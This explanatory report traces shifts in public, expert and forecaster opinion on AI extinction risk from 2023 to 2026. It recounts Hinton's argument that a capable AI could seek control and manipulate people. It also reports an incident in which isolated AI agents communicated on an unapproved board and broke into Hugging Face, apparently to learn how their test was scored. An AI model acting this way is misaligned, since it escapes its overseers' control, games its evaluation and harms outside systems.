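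Watching AI improve may matter more than using it. Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) describes surveys in which adults were more confident in AI's capabilities after ChatGPT's release than before it. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the extinction warnings, argued in the institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) that earlier AI had been "largely invisible", whereas chatbots gave people something tangible to be excited and anxious about.

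The news probably did not raise concern simply by making more people aware of AI. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 33% in August 2023. But in December, 31% of those who had heard a lot were more concerned than excited, compared with 39% of those who had heard a little. If 7% of Americans had gone from hearing a little to hearing a lot and taken on that group's views, national concern would have fallen by about half a percentage point (0.07 × 8).

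Instead, concern rose within both groups, by 16 points among people who had heard a lot and by 19 among those who had heard a little. Greater awareness cannot explain a rise within each group, but a change in what people were hearing could. In December the news was mostly about a surprising new chatbot, and by August it had also covered two open letters and Hinton's resignation.

The best hint that the extinction warnings themselves had an effect comes from Britain. Within days of the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, a YouGov poll recorded a 10-point rise in the share of respondents naming AI as a likely cause of human extinction. No other cause had gained, although the statement also mentioned pandemics and nuclear war. YouGov linked the rise to the headlines. But the previous poll was from February 2022, so ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter, which all appeared between the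 two polls, may also have contributed.

Taylor reports that two weeks after the extinction statement, 42% of 119 chief executives surveyed at a Yale event said AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years. Nobody had asked them before either, so the result cannot show whether the statement changed their minds.

The three explanations are also hard to separate because each contributed to the others. Reporters covered the warnings partly because millions of people had just tried ChatGPT. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, argues that Hinton's warning reached fewer people than later ones because in May 2023 AI was "mostly a story of astonishment" and there was no public backlash to build on. That may explain how far the warning spread, but Pew's measure of concern had its largest recorded rise in those months, so Americans were becoming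 uneasy without an organised backlash.

Most likely, ChatGPT and the coverage that followed it drove most of the general unease, while the warnings gave some people a specific reason to connect AI with extinction. This is an inference from the subjects of the poll questions. Pew's question is about daily life, which the open letters mostly didn't address, and the British question is about extinction, which most chatbot news didn't cover. Monthly surveys of the same people would have been much better evidence.

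### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton had spent his career trying to make AI more like the brain because he assumed that the brain worked better. He told TIME that during February 2023 he came to think that "the digital intelligence we've got now may be better than the brain already". He later told a panel at CBMM, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that the idea came to him while he was thinking about analogue computers, which could use less energy.

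Hinton argues that digital models can share knowledge much faster than people can. A model is a long list of numbers, so engineers can run identical copies of it on many computers. Each copy can learn from different data, and the copies can combine what they have learned by exchanging changes to those numbers. "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," Hinton said at a conference that Brown covered in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. By contrast, a person who understands quantum mechanics has to share that knowledge through the slow process of explaining it in sentences.

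According to Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke*, Hinton was also struck that PaLM, a Google model, could explain why a joke was funny. He thought GPT-4 was starting to show common sense. Google had announced PaLM in April 2022, so one of the models that impressed him came before ChatGPT, and most people never used it.

Hinton had a separate argument for why a very intelligent machine might be dangerous, which was a form of instrumental convergence. Once people let AI systems set their own subgoals, he argued, a capable system would tend to seek more control, because control helps with almost any task. If it was much smarter than people, it could manipulate them into acting on its behalf, even if it couldn't "directly pull levers".

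Hinton told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people, according to Fortune (2023). When CBS News asked him in March about the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he said only that it was "not inconceivable", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. Because he gave no number then, the 10% to 20% he has given since doesn't show how far his estimate of the risk moved.

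Bengio changed his mind more gradually. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on losing control of AI. He understood the argument but did not change course, because he thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away.

He first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found some, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed by its command of language and apparent reasoning. GPT-4 then made clear progress on deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing. He believed that OpenAI had probably achieved this mainly with more computing power and more or better data, without changing the basic design. He had also spent two years on a method of his own that might close the remaining gap. He shortened his estimate for the arrival of human-level AI to between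 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

The risks he had set aside became urgent once the date moved closer. He saw how cheaply someone could adapt a harmless chatbot for malicious purposes or turn it into an agent that acts on the internet. He started to read more about AI safety only after that, and he concluded that nobody yet knew how to control such an agent.

Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". His essay also credits Hinton's explanation of the advantages of digital hardware, but that explanation came from a talk in May, two months after Bengio signed the pause letter. Hinton's argument therefore seems to have strengthened a view that Bengio already held.

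Both men were explaining themselves after the fact, and Bengio warns that his own thinking is probably subject to bias. News reports are even less reliable. The BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, and Taylor repeated this, but Bengio denies saying it.

The two accounts help explain why other researchers could bring their timelines forward without raising their estimates of the risk. Bengio had dismissed the danger largely because it seemed far off, so a much earlier date removed his main reason for calm. Other researchers moved their dates less, and their forecast of 2047 in AI Impacts' 2023 survey is still later than Bengio's range of about 2028 to 2043. Anyone who had never dismissed the danger for being far off would also have had less reason to reconsider.

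### Why LeCun did not

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had seen the same systems, but in June 2023 he called the idea that AI poses a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". According to Taylor's report of his talk, he had "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, which was part of what worried the others. But he thought this was still many years away and that experts could be trusted to keep AI safe.

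He compared the question to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered, because nobody had invented the turbojet, but engineers later made it extremely reliable. Bengio had once held nearly the same view, expecting human-level AI to be so unlike existing systems that there was little point in designing safety measures for it yet. He changed his mind after GPT-4, which made him think that larger versions of existing systems might go most of the way. Much of their disagreement is about whether today's methods are an early form of the technology that will produce human-level AI.

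LeCun also argued that AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". Hinton had already argued that a system good at manipulating people could persuade them not to use the switch. He also thought that halting development might be rational, but that it was naive to expect it while companies and countries are competing. LeCun replied to such fears that people were projecting human nature onto machines, which need not want to take over anything. They disagree most directly here, because Hinton's argument about subgoals is meant to show that a machine could seek control without any humanlike desire for it.

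ChatGPT and GPT-4 left all of these points unsettled. They were strong evidence about how fast AI was improving, but much weaker evidence about whether people could control a machine smarter than themselves. Researchers could agree about the new systems' abilities and still disagree about the danger.

LeCun has not softened since. He and François Chollet, another prominent researcher, have warned that predictions of doom make people feel helpless (The Decoder, *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*). In May 2026, he made a similar complaint about warnings of mass unemployment (Angelo, 2026, *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*).

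### Why famous signatures don't show that the field moved

The signatures on the pause letter and the extinction statement don't show what the signers believed the year before, so they can't establish that AI researchers had suddenly become afraid, even though it looked that way. Hendrycks described the extinction statement to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced their concerns only in private. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble with the same aim of making severe risks easier to talk about. If the statement worked as intended, more people would have expressed worry publicly even if nobody had changed their mind.

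People also signed the pause letter for reasons other than fear of catastrophe. For *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology emailed 143 people, mostly early signatories, and received 37 contributions. A large majority of the contributors did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe, and almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter but signed it anyway, and valued it as a public statement by technology leaders that AI is too important to leave to the free market.

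Others worried about misinformation, scams, job losses or the growing power of a few companies. The 37 may not be typical of all signatories, but they show that the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many people expect a disaster.

Even those who feared extinction did not necessarily think it likely. James Koppel, one of the most worried people in the study, argued that a 1% chance of AI eradicating humanity would be reason enough not to build it. A researcher who put the risk at 5% in 2022, the median answer in AI Impacts' survey, could have signed the extinction statement in 2023 without changing that estimate.

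The signatories of the extinction statement were also too few to visibly move the field's median, even if all of them had become certain of catastrophe. There were about 350 of them, and not all were among the roughly 20,000 researchers on AI Impacts' 2023 list. If they had all been on it, they would have made up less than 2% of the list.

After signing both documents, Bengio wrote that the arguments he had once used to dismiss the danger were still common among AI researchers.

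## How capability advances, incidents and warnings from AI company staff moved each group

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead safety research at OpenAI, resigned and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a similar complaint. Leike's post on X received 6.1 million views, while Coxon's received more than 100 million within days, according to Lichtenberg. Between the two resignations, AI became far more capable, AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and many Americans turned against data centres. Much of the decline in public opinion of AI came before Coxon's post. The forecasters who revised their dates most sharply did so two months after the post, in response to an estimate of how fast AI was improving.

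### The quiet period

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, left in May 2024, the same month as Leike, amid disputes over safety. Neither departure seems to have alarmed the public for long. Concern about AI in daily life was flat in Pew's surveys between August 2023 and August 2024, and concern about extinction fell in YouGov's between November 2023 and late 2024. If the departures raised concern, the effect was too small or too brief for these surveys to detect.

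Lichtenberg suggests that much of the public saw the turmoil at OpenAI as an internal company matter. The board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and then taken him back, and the press covered this as a boardroom drama.

In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team and wrote that "the world is in peril". His post got roughly a million views in its first 48 hours. YouGov's polling figure on extinction from AI was barely higher at the start of April than in June 2025.

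### Forecasters bring their dates forward

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, regularly forecasts when AI will reach certain milestones. One milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier since then.

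The group made a much larger revision on 10 November. Its main evidence was a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, on how much Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. This is close to 2 to the power of 0.8, which treats AI as the cause of 80% of a doubling.

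The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI's share is still 80%, its contribution would be between about 1.2 and 2.4 times by the same calculation.

Even so, the forecasters had not expected anything like it. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had produced a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more by November. They concluded that the model was probably wrong and began looking for the reason.

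They also changed their forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had put the chance of it happening before 2029 at 50%. By November, they all thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

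Several methods led them to similar dates:

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which research is worth doing | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much AI staff say it speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research and development AI has automated | Late 2027 |
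| Run the group's full model, keeping only the outcomes that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

The first three methods extrapolate a recent trend. Only the last allows for AI further speeding up AI research, which is partly why it gives the earliest date. Much of the data comes from one company, so the agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems. Lifland and colleagues say that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but they doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

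Other forecasters reacted in the same way. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress, plausibly due to AI, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently" reach that threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues from METR's report that Anthropic had already reached it, and that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report.

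Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many people remain sceptical. These forecasters all follow AI closely and publish their views, so their revisions don't show how much the thousands of researchers surveyed by AI Impacts have changed theirs.

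*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared earlier predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, by a small margin. This is a reason to take company insiders seriously when they predict rapid AI progress, but it is much weaker support for their estimates of extinction risk, which nobody has been able to check against outcomes.

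### Did earlier dates mean higher risk?

AI researchers brought their forecast dates forward by 13 years between 2022 and 2023 without raising their median estimate of the risk, so the revisions of November 2026 don't necessarily imply greater pessimism. Lifland and colleagues focus on when superhuman AI researchers will arrive. They also say that companies are not on track to make such a system safe, and that an industry-wide pause is therefore "incredibly urgent". This judgement about the danger doesn't show whether, or by how much, their probability of catastrophe changed.

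Whether expecting AI sooner should have changed a forecaster's estimate of catastrophe risk depends on the period the estimate covers. Suppose she is certain that superhuman AI will arrive eventually and thinks there is a 20% chance that it causes a catastrophe soon afterwards. If she raises the chance of its arriving before 2030 from 40% to 80%, her estimate of the risk from AI arriving by then doubles, from 8% to 16%. Her estimate of the risk over all time stays at 20% unless she also thinks the lost years would have made AI safer.

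Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, explicitly linked faster progress to greater danger. In September he said recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. By November, according to Mowshowitz, he was calling for a pause and thought AI could take over within six to 12 months, though he was describing a possibility rather than a likely outcome.

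Other researchers accept that AI is improving rapidly but don't assume that superintelligence will follow. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on the same day as the AI Futures Project's revision. They call AI transformative and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they think AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations adapt than on its capabilities. They would put more effort into making society resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks.

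Much of the disagreement is about what AI can learn to do. Kapoor and his co-authors see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A coding agent can run a test to find out whether its program works, but finding out whether a line of research was worth pursuing may take years. If AI stays poor at that kind of judgement, it could do most of the routine work in a laboratory without causing explosive progress. Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, expect AI's research taste to keep improving until it surpasses that of the best humans. METR's estimate shows that one company has sped up, but it doesn't show which view of future progress is right.

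### The Hugging Face break-in and the employee letter

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had been communicating on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

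More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies then signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg reports that they included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. The Next Web later reported about 1,400 signatories.

Far more people at the leading companies signed this letter than signed the 2023 pause letter, and unlike the 2023 extinction statement, it asked for a specific policy. As in 2023, the signatures don't show that anyone had changed their mind about the risk. Signers may instead have come to see slowing down as politically possible.

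The AI Futures Project's forecast dates hardly moved in its August update, published a few weeks after the break-in. Those forecasts are about when AI will reach certain abilities, while the break-in was mainly evidence about whether companies can control their agents. The break-in should matter more for estimates of catastrophe risk, but no survey of AI researchers covers the weeks before and after it.

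The effect of the Hugging Face break-in on the public is also hard to isolate. Pew's 2026 survey, which ended in June, and YouGov's spring poll on extinction both came before it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. The break-in happened late in that period, so the increase may have had nothing to do with it.

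Politicians did react to the incident. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes Washington as already rattled by it when the September warnings arrived. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, mentioned both, writing that safety researchers were resigning while powerful models were breaking out of their labs.

### The warnings of September 2026

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked in AI research for about three years, first at OpenAI and then for roughly four months at Anthropic. In a post on X, he accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that executives tone down their language for the press but "express fear privately".

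Two researchers who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon that night. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at over 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or making it act as people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026). A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

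News reports tended to conflate these claims. Coxon was writing about the end of the decade, roughly four years away, whereas Hubinger's estimate covered ten years. Hubinger also clarified that he considered today's models low risk, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. He was worried about future systems that might become far more capable by repeatedly improving themselves. Marks's remark about senior staff is one employee's impression, and nobody has published a survey of Anthropic's employees to confirm it.

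Other experts' responses mostly matched what they had said before. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction seemed a "not unreasonable" estimate, the bottom of his earlier 10–20% range. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and longtime critic of the industry, was concerned about cyberattacks and disinformation but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI killed everyone. Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop" and said the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the dangers.

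Hubinger and Marks revealed views they already held, so their posts don't show that AI safety specialists became more pessimistic that week. The same is true of company leaders. Axios points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the year before that there was a 25% chance things would go "really, really badly". Such estimates became more widely known in September.

### The charge of fear marketing

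Anthropic was preparing for an initial public offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Critics suspected that the talk of extinction was advertising, because it implied that the company's product was very powerful. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or a deliberate attempt to stir up fear.

Coxon had denied in his original post that this was "a marketing stunt". He also told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That is a strong answer for Coxon himself, but it doesn't cover Hubinger and Marks, who still worked there, or the company's leaders.

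For them, the content of the warning is the better defence. Telling investors that a company has no plan for controlling its future products is unlikely to help sell shares. The warning also put the sale at risk, because David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, called for the offering to be paused until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. Company leaders had been issuing similar warnings for years before the planned sale.

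Still, an employee's sincere warning can be good publicity for a company, even if the company didn't plan it. Axios observes that people hear either hypocrisy or marketing when a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to go faster. It also suggests that insiders might be sincerely more worried than everyone else because they work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and with early training data on later ones. That access would make their warnings more informative, but outsiders can't check them.

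In a poll that Public First ran for Politico a few days after Coxon's post, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warned of humanity's destruction meant it. Another 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important (Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). But in a Quinnipiac University poll later that month, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

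### What the polls found afterwards

Four national polls came out in the three weeks after the warnings.

| Poll | Dates | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September | Risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most were worried |
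| YouGov for The Economist | 18–21 September | How serious AI's risks are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Future AI potentially threatening human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

These levels of worry are high, but without results from the same questions shortly before 8 September, we can't tell whether the warnings caused them.

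Results from different polls are a poor guide to how opinion changed over time. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of 1,770 adults in an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In Jain's poll the following summer, 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely. In Public First's September poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Read as a single series, these results would imply that belief fell sharply and rebounded within a year, which is implausible.

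"Moderate risk" is especially ambiguous, since an AI researcher could reasonably choose it whether they put the chance of extinction at 5% or 40%. The question also didn't specify a time frame. Counting only those who answered "significant" or "almost certain" lowers the figure from 63% to 37%.

YouGov measured the rise in liberals' fear of extinction from 2023, so the change can't be attributed to one week's news. Public First found a smaller political divide, with 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk.

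Quinnipiac offers the best short-term comparison, though on a different subject. It has asked three times whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives.

| Date published | More harm than good | More good than harm |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% |

The earlier figures are from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). The 11-point rise in expected harm came well before Coxon resigned, and the two-point fall since March could be due to chance. The September poll had 1,202 respondents, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026), and the margin of error for a change between two polls of that size is about four points before weighting.

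This suggests that the warnings didn't turn people against AI in general, or that those most likely to be persuaded already viewed it negatively. The warnings could still have increased fears of extinction, because someone can believe that AI may kill everyone in ten years and still find it useful for writing emails.

In a Quinnipiac poll taken two months after the Hugging Face break-in, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so, the danger Hubinger had described. News about the break-in was still coming out in mid-September, when The Express Tribune reported that OpenAI's agents had probed the site for weaknesses two months before the main attack.

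Many people wanted AI slowed down, but that wasn't new either. In Public First's poll, 48% said AI was "good enough" and favoured a pause, while 31% wanted development to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted development slowed but not stopped. In May, 71% had already told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

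It is unclear whether any rise in September lasted. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll published on 8 October, AP-NORC found that 64% of adults held that view. This is seven points below YouGov's May figure, but the polls came from different pollsters, so the gap doesn't show that public concern had eased. *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a single survey in which fear of AI outranked fear of a loved one dying or becoming seriously ill.

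### Why this warning spread

Coxon was less senior than Hinton, Sutskever or Leike, and his argument was not new, but he reached a much larger audience. One possible reason is that the public had already turned against the AI industry. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in Quinnipiac University polls. Among employed Americans, the share concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%.

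People directed that hostility at local data centres. Lichtenberg reports that, according to three separate trackers, opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, moving from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. By then, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, had moved to pause or restrict construction.

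People who already resent AI companies have more reason to share a post that accuses those companies of recklessness. This could explain why Leike's warning went largely unnoticed in 2024, when opposition to data centres barely existed. It explains the contrast with Sharma less well, since his post appeared just as opinion was turning and still drew about a hundredth of the views. Hostility over electricity bills may make people more willing to believe the worst of the industry, but that isn't the same as believing AI could cause extinction.

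A second explanation does not require any difference in public opinion. Economist Timur Kuran and legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a process in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it and make it seem more plausible still. Lichtenberg also describes a related "information cascade", in which people stop relying on their own judgement because so many others seem to agree.

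Suppose each person has one weak private clue about whether a warning is right. The first two people both endorse the warning. The third has a clue pointing the other way, but reasonably counts two clues against one and endorses the warning too. Everyone after that does the same, whatever their own clue. Thousands of endorsements can then rest on the evidence of two people.

Chance strongly affects which posts spread this way. A post that happens to pass some threshold of visibility, perhaps because of a website's algorithm, can spread widely while an almost identical one gets little attention. This fits the enormous difference in reach between similar messages. Because a true claim can set off a cascade as easily as a false one, 100 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right or wrong. The view count also overstates the size of the audience, because the same person can see a post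 several times.

The endorsements from Hubinger, Marks and Benton deserved more weight than endorsements from outsiders, because the three had firsthand knowledge of what was happening inside Anthropic. But as safety researchers at the same company, they had probably seen much of the same evidence and heard the same arguments, so their judgments were not fully independent.

The third possibility is that people were responding to new information. The probabilities were familiar to those who followed the subject, but most people had never heard the head of a safety team at a leading company say that AI might kill everyone and that the company had no plan to prevent it. The warnings also came after a year of large advances in AI's autonomy and hacking ability, and two months after a break-in that made AI escaping control much less hypothetical. METR's report on Anthropic offered firmer evidence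 that AI was accelerating its own development, but it did not appear until November, so it cannot explain the reaction in September.

These explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for a different part of the reaction. Public hostility and the break-in made an audience receptive, and a cascade would explain why this post, out of several similar ones, reached so many people. Neither is much help in estimating how many readers changed their view of the risk. Concern about extinction should have faded as news coverage declined if the reaction was mostly a cascade, but held steady or grown after METR's report if people were responding to evidence. YouGov could help distinguish the two by repeating its extinction question several times over the following months, with the same wording and position in the survey.

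## Whether argument alone changes people's estimates

To measure the effect of arguments, researchers can ask people how likely a catastrophe is, present the arguments, then ask again. This is more direct than polling around public warnings, which can't isolate that effect. Forecasters who argued with each other for weeks or months changed their estimates very little. People new to the subject seem to change theirs more, at least over a single evening.

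### Four months of debate

The longest test was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with superforecasters and experts in AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers. It ended a month before ChatGPT's release. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director explains that the tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts in private, then revised them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants also had to explain their forecasts, and they wrote more than five million words in doing so.

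In 2022, the organisers could not pay participants for accurate forecasts about 2100, so they gave cash to those whose comments and explanations teammates voted most useful. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the bonuses also depended on how well people predicted other participants' forecasts. This rewarded participants for understanding the other side, which they could do without changing their own minds.

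| Median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 | First stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Difference | 5.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Ratio | 12 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

The gap halved in percentage points, but only because the experts lowered their estimates. The superforecasters also lowered theirs slightly, moving further from the experts' original figure, so if the debate persuaded anyone, it was the experts, who became less worried.

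Karger is reluctant to attribute even that fall to the debate. News about growing attention to AI safety might have reassured the experts during those months. The fall is statistically significant only if the forecasts are treated as independent, but teammates had spent months influencing one another. According to a reader's comment on the institute's announcement, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. If the first-stage median included people who later left, their departure could explain some of the fall without anyone having changed their mind. The tournament also had no comparison group of people who reconsidered their forecasts without debating.

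Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, thought they varied a lot in quality. In some, an expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion isn't evidence, and neither would change their mind. In others, someone would point out a fact the other person had forgotten, and that person would revise their forecast.

Participants argued through written comments on a website, which probably made persuasion harder. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then waiting so long for feedback that they had forgotten the details. Another had wanted to set up calls to find the source of disagreements.

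Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where no result would soon prove them wrong. People who weighed evidence methodically should have learned something from four months of other people's reasoning. The researchers also point out that the participants who believed most strongly in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

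The first of those patterns can also arise without bias. Karger told Rodriguez that it is hard to tell a flat line from the start of an exponential curve. Two people can therefore agree about the next two years of AI and disagree completely about 2100. Overestimating how worried everyone else is fits the bias explanation better.

Many of the experts had probably also heard the arguments before, since about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. For those experts, the tournament mostly tested whether hearing familiar arguments again would change their estimates.

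### Which side has been more accurate

If one group had proved much better at forecasting, its estimate of extinction risk would deserve more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

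On AI, however, both groups had badly underestimated progress, superforecasters even more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
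| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depended on language models improving quickly, so they aren't separate tests of judgement. Anyone who missed that improvement was likely to be wrong on every row.

Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Expecting rapid change therefore made experts more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen, which is part of why neither group was more accurate overall.

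People who underestimated AI's progress did not necessarily underestimate its danger, because the benchmark results bear mainly on how soon very capable AI will arrive, not on whether it would then kill everyone. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median among just over 20 AI experts rose from 2% to 6%.

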